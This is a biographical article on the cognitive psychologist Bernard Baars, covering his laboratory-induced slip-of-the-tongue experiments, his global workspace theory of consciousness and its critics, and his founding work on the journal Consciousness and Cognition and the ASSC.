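# Bernard Baars: the career of the psychologist who proposed global workspace theory

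## Education, early posts and the experiments on slips of the tongue

Bernard J. Baars, born in Amsterdam in 1946, is an American cognitive psychologist known for global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. In this theory, mental content becomes conscious when it enters a central exchange with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to many specialised unconscious processes.

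When Baars was a student, in the 1960s, American psychology had only partly emerged from behaviourism, the school that restricted the science to observable behaviour. John B. Watson had set out its programme in 1913, and B. F. Skinner became its best-known later advocate. Behaviourists recorded stimuli, responses and the rewards that followed. They excluded thoughts, images and intentions from their explanations because only the person who had them could observe them. From the 1950s onwards, cognitive psychologists brought inner processes back indirectly. They treated the mind as a system that stores, selects and transforms information, and inferred its workings from reaction times, patterns of recall and errors. At first this did rather little for the study of consciousness itself, and researchers could publish on attention or short-term memory without using the word "consciousness".

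Baars described the atmosphere of his early career in *On Consciousness*, a Scientific American interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman. He began in philosophy, took from A. J. Ayer the view that English-language philosophy since Bertrand Russell was not empirical, and changed to psychology. His introductory professor assigned George A. Miller's *Psychology: The Science of Mental Life*, whose title broke the behaviourists' rule against talking about mental life. When he started as a cognitive scientist, which he dates to 1980, behaviourism was still powerful and his colleagues regarded the direct study of consciousness as "career suicide". He was recalling this some forty years later, and parts of his account are too sweeping. He told Kaufman, for example, that science had neglected consciousness for about a century after William James, yet in the same conversation he cited Wilder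 Penfield, the Montreal neurosurgeon who from the 1930s operated on some 1,200 awake patients and asked them what they experienced.

### Training and posts

Baars moved to California with his family in 1958, when he was about twelve. He took a bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1970 and a doctorate in cognitive psychology there in 1977, with a dissertation entitled *Is there semantic editing before speech articulation?* UCLA was well suited to this question because the linguist Victoria Fromkin was collecting and analysing speech errors there, and the psychologist Donald MacKay held a federal grant from 1971 to 1978 to study serial order in speech, or how speakers get sounds and words into the right sequence. MacKay's curriculum vitae (2023) lists Baars among the graduate students he mentored. The list also includes undergraduates and students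 he shared with colleagues, so it shows that the two worked together but not who formally supervised the dissertation.

MacKay's influence on Baars went beyond speech errors. Baars told Scientific American of a "beautiful experiment" in which MacKay played different words in each of a listener's ears. The listener attended to one ear and was unaware of what was played in the other, but a word in the ignored ear could change how the listener understood an ambiguous word in the attended one.

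The reference entry *Baars, Bernard J(oseph)* is the most specific record of the posts that followed. It lists two fellowships in 1975, before Baars had finished his doctorate, at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and at the University of Minnesota's Center for Research in Human Learning. In 1977 he became assistant professor of psychology at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. Later biographies call him a "professor" there, but the lower rank is more precise and more likely for someone in the year of his doctorate. He spent 1979–80 as a Sloan scholar at the Center for Human Information Processing at the University of California, San Diego, and 1985–86 as a visiting scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, in a MacArthur Foundation programme on conscious and unconscious mental processes. In 1986 he joined the Wright Institute, a graduate school of psychology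 in Berkeley, as associate professor.

### Making people slip

Speech errors had interested scholars since the 1890s, but they are hard to study. Speakers rarely make them. Levelt (1992), in *Accessing words in speech production*, cites a count of 191 slips in a spoken corpus of 200,000 words, about one per thousand. A researcher who collects errors from ordinary speech has to wait for them, may mishear them, and cannot vary the conditions. Levelt names Baars, Michael Motley and MacKay as the pioneers of producing the errors in a laboratory instead.

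Baars and Motley, a communication researcher, introduced their method, SLIP (Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition), in 1974. A spoonerism is an exchange of sounds between words, as in "par cark" for "car park". Nooteboom and Quené (2008) explain in *Self-monitoring and feedback* that the idea came from a children's trick. If someone repeats "poke" many times and is then asked what the white of an egg is called, they may well answer "yolk".

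In the laboratory version, a participant silently reads a series of word pairs, each shown for about a second. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a typical run: "dog bone", "dust ball", "dead bug", "deer back", "doll bed". In each pair a *d* word comes before a *b* word. The next pair, "barn door", reverses the two sounds, and a signal then tells the participant to say it aloud quickly. Because the participant has got used to *d* before *b*, they sometimes say "darn bore". The experimenters know in advance which error to expect, so they can choose pairs that will produce a real phrase or nonsense, something grammatical or ungrammatical, or something innocent or rude. Baars and his colleagues later did the same with whole words. For example, a speaker who has to produce "She touched her nose and picked a flower" may swap two of the words and say something embarrassing.

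Baars, Motley and MacKay used the technique in 1975 to test whether slips are more likely when they form real words. They compared pairs such as "barn door", which slips into two real words, with pairs such as "bad game", which slips into "gad bame". Both kinds of pair were primed equally, so if speech errors were purely mechanical, both kinds of slip should have been equally common. Slips that formed words were clearly more frequent, a result that psycholinguists now call lexical bias. Complete exchanges were rare overall. They occurred on 8.2 per cent of test presentations in the paper's second experiment, the highest rate in Nooteboom and Quené's survey of published SLIP studies, where the lowest was 0.8 per cent. Nooteboom and Quené also pooled eight later experiments by Nooteboom and other researchers, in which 10,880 test trials produced 366 complete exchanges, 234 of them forming real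 words and 132 forming nonsense.

The three psychologists inferred from the bias that speakers plan a sequence of sounds and edit it before speaking, partly by checking whether it consists of words. Nonsense fails this check more often, so fewer nonsense slips are heard. Baars drew out a further consequence in a 1985 conference paper, *Empirical evidence for a global workspace theory of voluntary control*. An exchange of consonants is an error in the ordering of sounds. If its likelihood depends on whether the result is a word, then something at the level of words affects the ordering after it has begun. In that case, speech planning cannot follow the strictly downward sequence from meaning to word to sound that some linguists then proposed.

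The second result in the 1975 paper became the contested one. Participants saw nonsense pairs, some of which could slip into real words. The advantage of word slips disappeared when everything on the list was nonsense, but returned when the experimenters mixed real words in among the fillers. Baars later described this as if the speakers had dropped the whole criterion while it was of no use to them. That looks much more like a check under some kind of control than a fixed by-product of how the brain stores words.

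### Shock, sex and Freud

Motley and Baars found that the meaning of earlier words, like their sound, can push a speaker toward a slip. A slip becomes much more likely when some of the preceding word pairs are related to it in meaning. In work published in 1979 with Carl Camden, they used the participants' situation, rather than the word list, as the prime. Participants who expected that they might receive an electric shock made more slips like "bad shock" (from "shad bok"). Men tested by an especially attractive woman were more likely to turn "lake muv" into "make love". Baars's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, the group sizes or the rates. In 1984, Baars and a colleague named Jabbour used a standard procedure to put people into a depressed mood and found that slips such as "feel down" (from "deel fown") became significantly more common.

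In *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips* (1979), Baars, Motley and Camden presented this as a test of Freud. They reasoned that if slips reveal a speaker's private state, as Freud thought, the check before speech should use criteria of meaning that depend on the speaker's personality and situation. They reported that the prediction held.

These experiments support less of Freud's theory than the phrase "Freudian slip" suggests. In *Freudian slips revisited* (2000), the psychologist James Reason, an authority on human error, quotes Freud's view that the suppression of an intention to speak is "the indispensable condition" for a slip of the tongue. Freud granted that distraction, fatigue and strong associations make slips easier, but he thought a slip also required a wish the speaker wants to hide. The participants who expected a shock had shocks on their minds but were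 hiding nothing, and Freud considered that sort of influence secondary. The men with the attractive experimenter come nearer to his case, since they may have had a thought they would rather not voice, but even there the experimenters chose the phrase and designed the word list to produce it. The studies show that a speaker's preoccupations can influence which of several already likely errors occurs. They do not show whether unprompted slips have hidden motives.

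The same group also studied slips that speakers have reason to avoid. In a 1982 study, Motley, Camden and Baars found that participants made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones. The electrical response of the skin, a standard sign of surprise or arousal, changed on the taboo trials even when the speaker got the words right. Baars took this to mean that the speaker had formed the rude phrase internally, detected the mismatch and stopped it. The skin response is good evidence that the speaker formed the phrase, but somewhat weaker evidence that the speaker then stopped it, because a person might register a rude possibility without that being what prevented the slip. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* reviews some supporting evidence from brain imaging, including a study in which taboo trials produced more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that many researchers connect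 with holding back an action.

The taboo effect does not always appear. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, gave a French version of the task to 55 people, with 32 neutral and 32 taboo targets, and found no significant difference between the two kinds. They argue for the psychoanalytic view that every slip is partly a product of defence, and their measures of defensiveness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in how many slips people made. But participants made only 37 slips in total, fewer than one each, and the same measures explained nothing about the taboo slips, where one would most expect defence to matter.

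### Editing or feedback

The more serious challenge to the 1975 inference came from within psycholinguistics, where Gary Dell and Peter Reich proposed in 1980 and 1981 that lexical bias needs no editor. In their model, words and sounds are units in a network. Planning "barn door" activates the two words, which activate their sounds, and the sounds send some activation back to every word that contains them. If the sounds of "darn bore" briefly become the most active, the error grows stronger because "darn" and "bore" are also words, and their units receive activation and return it. A nonsense string has no word units to reinforce it, so slips that form real words are more likely even before any check could take place. The model also accounts for other known facts, for instance that speakers are more likely to replace a word with one that resembles it in both sound and meaning.

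Baars conceded in 1985 that Dell and Reich's computer simulation reproduced the lexical bias, but he argued that a network that had to satisfy many levels of constraint at once would fill with background noise and make far too many errors. Nobody had yet simulated such a network. He also argued that the skin response suggested a comparison between plan and standard, and the network had no mechanism for making one. His best argument was the context effect, because a network in which everything activates everything else should not be able to drop one criterion entirely and then restore it.

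Much of the argument therefore depended on the context effect, which nobody checked closely for a long time. Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen repeated the design in a conference paper, *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, subtitled "A Related Beply to Baars et al. (1975)". Participants named nonsense pairs such as "pood gath", which slips into "good path", or "pooth gad", which slips into more nonsense. The fillers were either all nonsense or a mixture of words and nonsense. As in the original study, there was a lexical bias in the mixed list and none in the pure nonsense list. If this happens because an editor catches nonsense only in the mixed list, nonsense slips should be rarer there. They were not rarer, but word slips were more common. The researchers also suggested that some of the errors recorded with this method might be misreadings of the screen rather than slips in speaking,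 and early results from a second experiment suggested that such misreadings happen easily.

In 2005 the same three researchers published a well-controlled version of the experiment with the same main finding but a different explanation. Nooteboom and Quené report that Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen now treated the mixed list as the normal case and concluded that speakers suppress *word* slips when the list is all nonsense. A real word stands out in such a list, so a monitor that adapts to its context will stop it. This explanation requires word slips to outnumber nonsense slips before the monitor checks them, which the three attributed to Dell's feedback, so Baars's editor kept only a smaller role in their account.

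Nooteboom and Quené reached a similar position in 2008 after two further SLIP experiments. They complained, with some justice, that researchers since 1975 had grouped different kinds of error together because there were so few of them. In the eight pooled experiments, complete exchanges show a strong lexical bias, while exchanges that speakers broke off after the first sound show none (172 toward words, 177 toward nonsense). Somebody who says "g… bad game" has stopped too soon to be reacting to the sound of their own voice, so they must have caught the error in inner speech. This independently supports the general claim that people monitor their speech before they utter it. Nooteboom and Quené's results favour two sources for lexical bias, feedback first and then monitoring. The 1975 finding has thus held up better than the 1975 explanation. The method is still in use, and *Slips of the tongue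 in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* adapted it for recordings of brain activity.

### The books of 1986 and 1992

Baars's first book, *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986), is a history of the change he had lived through as a student. He interviewed psychologists who had taken part in it, including behaviourists. He argued that the revolution was a change of metatheory, meaning the assumptions psychologists share about what their evidence shows. Behaviourists treated behaviour as their subject matter, while cognitive psychologists recorded much the same behaviour and used it to infer processes that nobody can observe. His slip experiments took the cognitive approach, using what people said aloud to infer what happened just before they spoke.

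The second book that grew out of this period is a collection Baars edited, published by Plenum in 1992. The entry *Baars, Bernard J(oseph)* gives its title as *The Experimental Psychology of Human Error: Implications for the Architecture of Voluntary Control*, but the publisher lists it as *Experimental Slips and Human Error: Exploring the Architecture of Volition*. Baars contributed a chapter on a dozen techniques for inducing slips in speech and action, all based on competing plans. He had proposed in 1980, as the review *Speech errors* records, that such competition triggers slips. *Errors, Ambiguity, and Awareness in Language Perception and Production*, by his old teacher MacKay (1992), considers a speaker who means to say "cow tracks" but says "track cows". The plural ending has moved to a new word, and the speaker, without deliberately choosing to, gives it the *z* sound that "cow"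 requires instead of the *s* that "track" would have taken. If unconscious processes can choose correctly among alternatives, then flexible choice cannot be the mark of a conscious act, although some psychologists, including Reason, had supposed it was.

Baars had already argued in 1985 that slips were connected to voluntary control. A slip is an action that would not have happened if the right knowledge had reached the plan in time. The speaker knows that "darn bore" is wrong and would usually have avoided it with another moment to think, so the knowledge was there but did not reach the plan in time. Baars wanted to know what normally lets knowledge pass between processes that otherwise work separately, and he had come to believe that consciousness was a large part of the answer.

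## Global workspace theory and the books that set it out

Baars's theory began with a mismatch between two things psychologists already knew. Conscious experience is serial and holds very little at any moment, while the nervous system works unconsciously in many places at once, and nobody has measured the capacity of that unconscious work. Someone reading a novel is conscious of the words and perhaps of an inner voice, but not of the chair, their eye movements or the grammatical analysis needed to understand the words, although their nervous system handles all of these at once. In *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) say the founding question was how such a limited stream can emerge from such a large system. Baars told Scientific American that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Donald Norman and Daniel Kahneman, among others, had noticed the conflict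 before him.

### The idea from Newell's group, and the dates

The beginnings of an answer came from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University took up a challenge from ARPA, the American defence research agency, to build a program that could recognise 1,000 spoken words. No available method could do this, so the group combined many weak ones. Each specialist program wrote its guesses about the sound to a shared memory, called the "blackboard" or global workspace. The other programs could read those guesses, add their own and vote, and the system chose the guess with the most support. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy, 2013) reports that the system recognised nearly 1,000 ordinary words despite echoes, background noise and mumbling speakers.

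Newell's group was not trying to explain consciousness, but Baars saw that its shared memory, like conscious experience, was small yet open to every specialist in the system. In *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (2005), he credits himself with making the empirical connection, but in an interview that year, Ramsøy's *Global Workspace Theory* (2005), he acknowledged that Norman had already made similar suggestions by 1983.

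Sources give different dates for global workspace theory. Baars says he proposed it in 1982. His first publication on it, a chapter called "Conscious contents provide the nervous system with coherent, global information", appeared in 1983. He may have worked the idea out in 1982 and published it the next year. Reference works often give 1988, which is too late for the theory's origin but is the year he set it out in full in his book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*.

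The 1988 book develops the theory through seven models. The first contains only the specialists and the workspace. Later models add unconscious contexts and the requirement that conscious content be informative, then goals, voluntary action, attention and finally the self. James Newman, who later worked with Baars on a neural version of the theory, described the book as an attempt to bring several contrasts under one metaphor, including those between serial and parallel processing and between selective attention and diffuse activation of the cortex.

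### From specialists to broadcast

Seeing a coffee cup on a table, an example from the 2013 paper, shows how the parts work together. Separate areas of the visual system respond to the cup's edges, colour, texture and sheen, and others respond to the kind of object it is. Each area is a specialist that processes one sort of information unconsciously.

The specialists then cooperate and compete. Signals that fit together strengthen one another and form a coalition, while incompatible ones suppress each other. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, illustrates this competition. A viewer sees one face in front, then the other, but never both at once. When one coalition wins, its content occupies the workspace and the person sees the cup.

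The workspace then broadcasts this content to the rest of the system for about 100 to 200 milliseconds, according to the 2013 estimate. Specialists in memory, language and movement all receive it. Most don't use it, but one may supply the word "cup", another may prepare the hand to reach, and a third may retrieve the fact that the coffee has been there since breakfast. Baars and colleagues compare the broadcast to a fire alarm. Whoever sounds the alarm cannot know who will be needed, so everyone hears it and responds according to local conditions. The receivers that can contribute then send signals back to the source, and the exchange narrows to them.

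This also suggests an answer to the original puzzle of why the conscious stream is so narrow. If a message has to reach the whole system, two messages at once would interfere with each other. In 2013, Baars and his co-authors offered interference as a possible explanation for the limit on conscious capacity, which they put at one to four unrelated items, but they wrote that the limit had no satisfactory explanation yet.

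Contexts, the last part of the mechanism, are unconscious processes that shape what becomes conscious. A person who looks at a single stationary point of light in a dark room soon sees it wander, because nothing around it supplies a spatial frame. Damage to the right parietal cortex, which holds maps of the space around the body, can make the left half of objects and scenes disappear from experience. Baars treated goals as contexts too. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue rejects wrong candidates at once, so something unconscious must be constraining the search. In 2013 he and his co-authors renamed contexts "frames", because psychologists had begun to use the older word in other ways.

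The broadcast is the best-known part of the theory, but Baars had proposed five necessary conditions for a conscious event. In his preface to the 2011 electronic edition of the 1988 book, he complained that many discussions dealt with "only one-fifth of the theory". The 2013 paper lists five properties. A conscious content must be broadcast, be internally consistent, be informative enough to make the receivers adapt, and interact with an implicit self-system. The fifth property is limited capacity, with an operating cycle of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

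### Contrastive analysis

Baars needed a way to study consciousness experimentally before he could test these ideas. Scientists usually learn about something by comparing its presence with its absence, but people can't observe the absence of their own consciousness because they lose the ability to observe as it fades. At the start of the 1988 book, Baars proposed a solution called contrastive analysis, which compares two events that seem to differ only in that one is conscious and the other is not.

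Masked words provide a good pair of conscious and unconscious cases to compare. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen, and the participant reads it. On other trials, the experimenter flashes the same word for the same time but follows it immediately with a pattern, called a mask, and the participant reports seeing no word. The eye receives the word both times, so a difference in later brain activity may reflect what consciousness adds. Baars (1997), in *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, names other sources of such pairs, including selective attention and skills that become automatic with practice.

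The conscious and unconscious cases in each pair differ in more than consciousness. A person who sees a word can also report it, remember it and make a decision about it, so the comparison includes the brain activity behind those abilities too. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, make this criticism of contrastive methods in general. It applies particularly to Baars, because his working test for a conscious event is whether the person can report it accurately.

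### A theatre for general readers

*In the Theater of Consciousness: The Workspace of the Mind* (Oxford University Press, 1997) presented the theory to general readers through an extended theater metaphor. Conscious contents are actors in a spotlight on a stage. Attention directs the spotlight, the unconscious specialists sit in the dark as the audience, and the contexts work behind the scenes like a director and a playwright. The metaphor clarifies a distinction Baars had drawn more technically in 1988, between attention, which selects, and consciousness, which is what has been selected. It was also easy for his critics to attack.

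### The evidence as it stood in 2002

In 2002, Baars gave three reasons why the theory had made little impression at first: consciousness was controversial, the evidence was extensive but indirect, and theories that tried to integrate a whole field were out of fashion. He told Ramsøy that he had expected everybody to see the point immediately and was very disappointed when cognitive psychologists largely avoided it. Brain scientists resisted it much less.

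By 2002 brain imaging had given Baars more direct evidence, and he listed seven predictions. Conscious perception should give access to widespread brain regions, while unconscious processing of a stimulus should stay within sensory areas. Consciousness should also be necessary for understanding new combinations of words, for working memory, for many kinds of learning and for voluntary control. The last two predictions linked consciousness to selective attention and to the brain's "self" systems.

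The first prediction had the best support. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues had used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan 15 people while they looked at masked and visible words. Masked words activated mainly visual cortex. Visible words also activated parietal and frontal areas, and the response in the left fusiform gyrus, a visual region involved in reading, was twelve times as strong as for masked words. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues had recorded from single cells in macaques during binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the animal perceives only one at a time. In early visual cortex, 12 to 20 per cent of cells responded whether or not the animal perceived the image. In areas involved in recognising objects, 90 per cent of cells responded to the perceived image and none to the other. A human study of rivalry used magnetoencephalography, which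 measures the brain's magnetic fields, and found signals 50 to 80 per cent stronger for the perceived image at many sensors.

These results were striking for their time, but they support different parts of the theory. The fMRI study shows activity spreading, as a broadcast should. The macaque recordings show where in the visual system activity begins to follow perception, which many other theories could accommodate. For some of the remaining predictions, Baars relied on findings older than the theory. His evidence on voluntary control included a 1967 experiment in which people who could hear the activity of a single motor unit (one nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives) learned to play drumrolls on it. This result fits the theory well, but it was already known, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

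### Objections and replies

Baars's theatre metaphor left him open to the charge that he had revived what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "Cartesian theater", an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. Such an observer can't explain consciousness, because its own consciousness would also need explaining. Baars replied that his theatre has no inner observer, only an audience of unconscious specialised processes, none of which sees the show as a person would. The reply works, and Baars noted that Dennett had never made the charge against him. In 2001 Dennett wrote that theorists were converging on a version of the global neuronal workspace, the brain-based model that Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux had developed, and he credited Baars with describing the consensus in much the same terms in 1988.

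A harder objection is that the theory explains access and leaves out experience. Broadcasting might account for a person's ability to name the cup, remember it and reach for it without explaining why seeing it feels like anything. J. W. Dalton argued in 1997 that Baars had, at best, explained what consciousness does. Ramsøy asked Baars in 2005 whether the broadcast is consciousness itself or only spreads contents that are already conscious. Baars did not choose, saying that it was too early to expect sufficient conditions from any theory and that physicists still lacked them for gravity after four centuries. This is a reasonable defence of an unfinished theory, but it concedes Dalton's point for now. The objection is still current. The neurologist Melanie Boly, a proponent of the rival integrated information theory, maintains in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (2026) that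 consciousness and cognition need different kinds of explanation.

*Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023) raises another objection to the theory's functional definition. The bloodstream also pools information, carried by hormones and other signals, and delivers it to cells throughout the body, so it might count as a global workspace. This example is a stronger objection to a definition based on broadcast alone than to one that requires all five of Baars's conditions, since hormones do not compete to fill the blood with a single consistent message.

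Baars has been least patient with the "hard problem", David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience. He told Scientific American that it has no supporting evidence and is untestable, and that he makes a rule of ignoring untestable ideas. He is entitled to work on something else, but calling the question untestable doesn't answer it. He also likes to compare the hard problem to vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special life force, which biologists abandoned without refuting it. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Vitalists doubted that chemistry could account for growth and reproduction, and biologists then showed how it does. Chalmers grants that science may explain everything the brain does, but asks why experience accompanies it.

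### Baars's version and the neuronal workspace

Baars's theory and the global neuronal workspace share the idea of a broadcast but make different claims about the brain, though writers often treat them as one theory. In a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene put the age of the neuronal version at 28 years, which makes it about ten years younger than Baars's 1988 book. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), Dehaene and Changeux write that Baars had linked the workspace mainly to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and had mentioned only in passing that connections within the cortex might belong to it. They consider long-distance cortical connections essential, especially those between the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the parietal and cingulate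 cortices.

Baars admired this work but told Ramsøy that the prefrontal model was "perhaps too simple" and did not explain conscious seeing or hearing, though it might suit vaguer states such as a feeling of familiarity. In 2013 he and his co-authors argued instead that the workspace is a functional hub, a job that different regions can do at different times, and that a broadcast can start anywhere in the cortex and thalamus. The sight of one star on a dark night might start in the first visual area of the cortex, where spatial detail is finest. A coffee cup might start further along, where the brain represents whole objects, and the feeling of nearly remembering a word might start in the prefrontal cortex.

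The 2021 paper applied this view to a dispute over whether the prefrontal cortex is causally involved in consciousness. Omri Raccah and colleagues had reviewed experiments in which surgeons stimulated the brain electrically, and had concluded that it is not. Baars and colleagues answered that global workspace theory neither requires the prefrontal cortex for conscious vision nor excludes it. They argued that it does take part, because cells in the frontal eye fields, a prefrontal region, fire within about 60 milliseconds of a stimulus, while visual awareness takes around 300. This timing shows that the region is involved early in processing, but not that it helps to make anything conscious.

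A more general weakness of the paper is that it describes its theory as in accord with both the neuronal workspace and integrated information theory, although supporters of those two theories disagree about where in the brain consciousness arises. It also changes the coffee cup example, in which the broadcast now starts in the parietal cortex. A theory this flexible is hard to refute with evidence from the brain, yet Baars insists that scientific hypotheses must be falsifiable.

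### The Cogitate test

Supporters of the neuronal workspace and of integrated information theory agreed to a more demanding test, an adversarial collaboration, in which rival theorists settle in advance which results would count against each side and neutral researchers run the experiment. The Cogitate consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters locate it mainly at the back of the cortex. The neuronal workspace theorists, including Dehaene, predicted that the prefrontal cortex would be involved.

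The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. The consortium used fMRI with 120 of them and MEG with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The consortium asked whether each theory's favoured region carried information about what the person was seeing, how activity there changed while the image stayed on the screen, and which regions communicated.

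The workspace theorists had some success with the first question. A computer could tell faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time using the electrodes in prefrontal cortex, and over 95 per cent of the time using those at the back of the cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But participants also saw which way each face was turned, and the researchers found almost no trace of this in prefrontal cortex, although they could read it easily from posterior areas.

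The clearest failure was on the second question. Dehaene's side had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, because each event changes what the person is conscious of. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the image appeared, but none showed both bursts. The method could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

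The measure of communication between brain regions that both sides had agreed on supported neither theory. An exploratory measure found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas, which were consistent with workspace theory. Integrated information theory failed its central test here because the sustained synchrony it requires at the back of the cortex did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that supporters of the neuronal workspace have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

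Cogitate tested the neuronal workspace, not Baars's version. If a broadcast can start in any region, a face's orientation might be broadcast from visual cortex, and the burst of activity when an image disappears need not be prefrontal. The results may still be a problem for his theory, because a broadcast has to reach other regions. If details that people plainly see never reach the prefrontal cortex, the broadcast is less global than the theory's name implies. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw that theorists could protect a theory's computational core by changing their claims about the brain, which Baars had left himself free to do years earlier.

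### The complaint against grand theories

The neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale object to this kind of freedom in "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?" (*Neuron*, October 2026). They complain that Cogitate left both theories largely intact even though its data had challenged predictions of each. In their view, the core claims are so vague that negative findings can be dismissed as "implementation problems". Their example of real progress is a discovery that no grand theory had predicted. Twenty years earlier, Owen had found that a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state could imagine playing tennis when asked, with the same brain response as healthy volunteers.

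In describing Owen and Goodale's argument, Highfield names Dehaene's neuronal workspace, integrated information theory and higher-order thought theory. The charge of vagueness nevertheless fits Baars's version of the workspace better than Dehaene's, because Dehaene specified where in the brain to look, although he was wrong about part of it. The argument is weaker against contrastive analysis, which is a way of designing experiments that anyone can use without accepting the workspace. Baars also drew on the kind of research that Owen and Goodale recommend, including Goodale's work with David Milner on unconscious vision, which he cited as evidence for contexts.

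Another critique from autumn 2026 bears on the puzzle Baars started from. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. Baars took the idea of that stream from William James and treated it as a fact to explain. If the assumption is wrong, the narrow side of his puzzle must be described differently before any workspace can account for it.

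## The journal, the scientific society and the years at The Neurosciences Institute

When Baars started out as a cognitive scientist, there was no scientific society like the one he later helped to found. Goodale, who was its president in 1999, and Owen, who takes over in 2027, both doubt that grand theories of consciousness have been worthwhile.

### The journal

Baars and William P. Banks, a psychologist at Pomona College in California, launched *Consciousness and Cognition* with Academic Press in 1992. They opened the first issue with a two-page editorial, "On Returning to Consciousness". Brakel (1994), in *Cognitive Science*, noted the editorial for readers of the *Psychoanalytic Quarterly*. The word "returning" fits Baars's view that science had long neglected consciousness. In the mid-1990s he agreed with the philosopher John Searle that psychologists and neuroscientists ought to be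 embarrassed about this neglect, but he thought it was visibly ending.

Semir Zeki, a neurobiologist at University College London, disputed this history when he reviewed the journal's 1995 volume in Times Higher Education (*Great Thinkers need apply*, 1996). He found it hard to believe that behaviourism could have silenced scientists who were making real advances, and pointed out that neurologists and physiologists such as Charles Sherrington and Wilder Penfield had worked on consciousness long before the revival. Zeki attributed the revival to new methods. In his account, few people worried about consciousness while they were recording from single cells in anaesthetised brains, but they had to consider it once they recorded from awake animals, and brain imaging then made it unavoidable. Zeki is probably right that the new methods did more than any editorial to make the subject respectable.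 But his examples come from neurology and physiology, and Baars had made his career in psychology departments, where behaviourist pressure was stronger.

The 1995 volume shows the journal's range. Much of it dealt with implicit memory, or knowledge that affects what people do without their being aware of it. Joseph Bogen proposed that awareness depends on certain nuclei in the thalamus. V. S. Ramachandran described patients with parietal damage whose unconscious knowledge became conscious after someone ran cold water into one ear. John Kihlstrom judged the evidence on trauma and repressed memory too weak for the broad claims that others based on it. The volume also included an essay on belief in pain, a defence of Freud against Searle, and a reprint of a 1911 paper. Zeki saw no common theme, and noticed that two contributors referred to "the late" Bernard Katz, a physiologist who was alive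 and working in the next office. He concluded that the field had "precious little to show" for the hype, but that anyone interested in it should consult the volume. That was a fair verdict on the answers available in 1996, but it is a weaker criticism of a journal than of a theory, because a young field also needs somewhere to publish doubts like Kihlstrom's.

The Society for Mind Brain Sciences' *Board* page, an undated biography from an organisation that Baars co-founded, credits him and Banks with editing the journal for "over 15 years", which would take Baars to at least 2007. They may not have shared the work equally throughout, since the publisher's description of their 2003 sourcebook, reproduced on AbeBooks, lists only Banks as the journal's editor-in-chief. They published the sourcebook, *Essential Sources in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, with James Newman. It collected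 almost seventy articles on subjects from vision and inner speech to coma and hypnosis, so lecturers could assign the evidence in one volume.

### The society

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) was founded in 1994, according to its *About Us* page, and held a short inaugural session in November 1995 during the Psychonomic Society's conference in Los Angeles. Its first executive board, formed in 1996, had six members: Baars, Banks, Stanley Klein, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and David Chalmers, and Patrick Wilken, who had co-founded the journal *Psyche* in 1992. The society publishes no separate list of founders, so the board is the best guide to who they were. The first full conference took place in June 1997 at the Claremont Colleges, which include Banks's own college. The society lists Baars first among its presidents, for 1997, and gives his affiliation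 as the Wright Institute.

The University of Arizona had already held large conferences for consciousness researchers in Tucson in 1994 and 1996. *Flashback* (Horgan, 2016) is a sceptical reporter's account of the first. Its chief organiser, the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, compared the event to Woodstock. Andrew Weil, a well-known advocate of alternative medicine, said that he and a friend had shared hallucinations after smoking dried toad venom. Another speaker explained human thoughts as quantum fluctuations in the energy of the universe. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Walter Freeman also presented theories about neurons, and Chalmers gave his talk on the hard problem.

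One participant who had been in Tucson the year before found the Claremont meeting smaller, less eclectic and perhaps less exciting, but better suited to serious scientific exchange. Koch and Freeman spoke at Claremont too, along with Baars, Goodale, the philosopher Ned Block and the memory researcher Daniel Schacter. The meetings therefore differed less in which scientists came than in who else spoke. Baars did not treat them as rivals. He gave a talk in Tucson in 2008, and by then he was also teaching for the University of Arizona.

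Baars also taught for the young ASSC. In October 1997, he and the psychologist Katharine McGovern led a ten-day electronic seminar for the society, the second in a series. ISSS's *Consciousness and Self in the Brain* (1997) preserves the seminar's opening.

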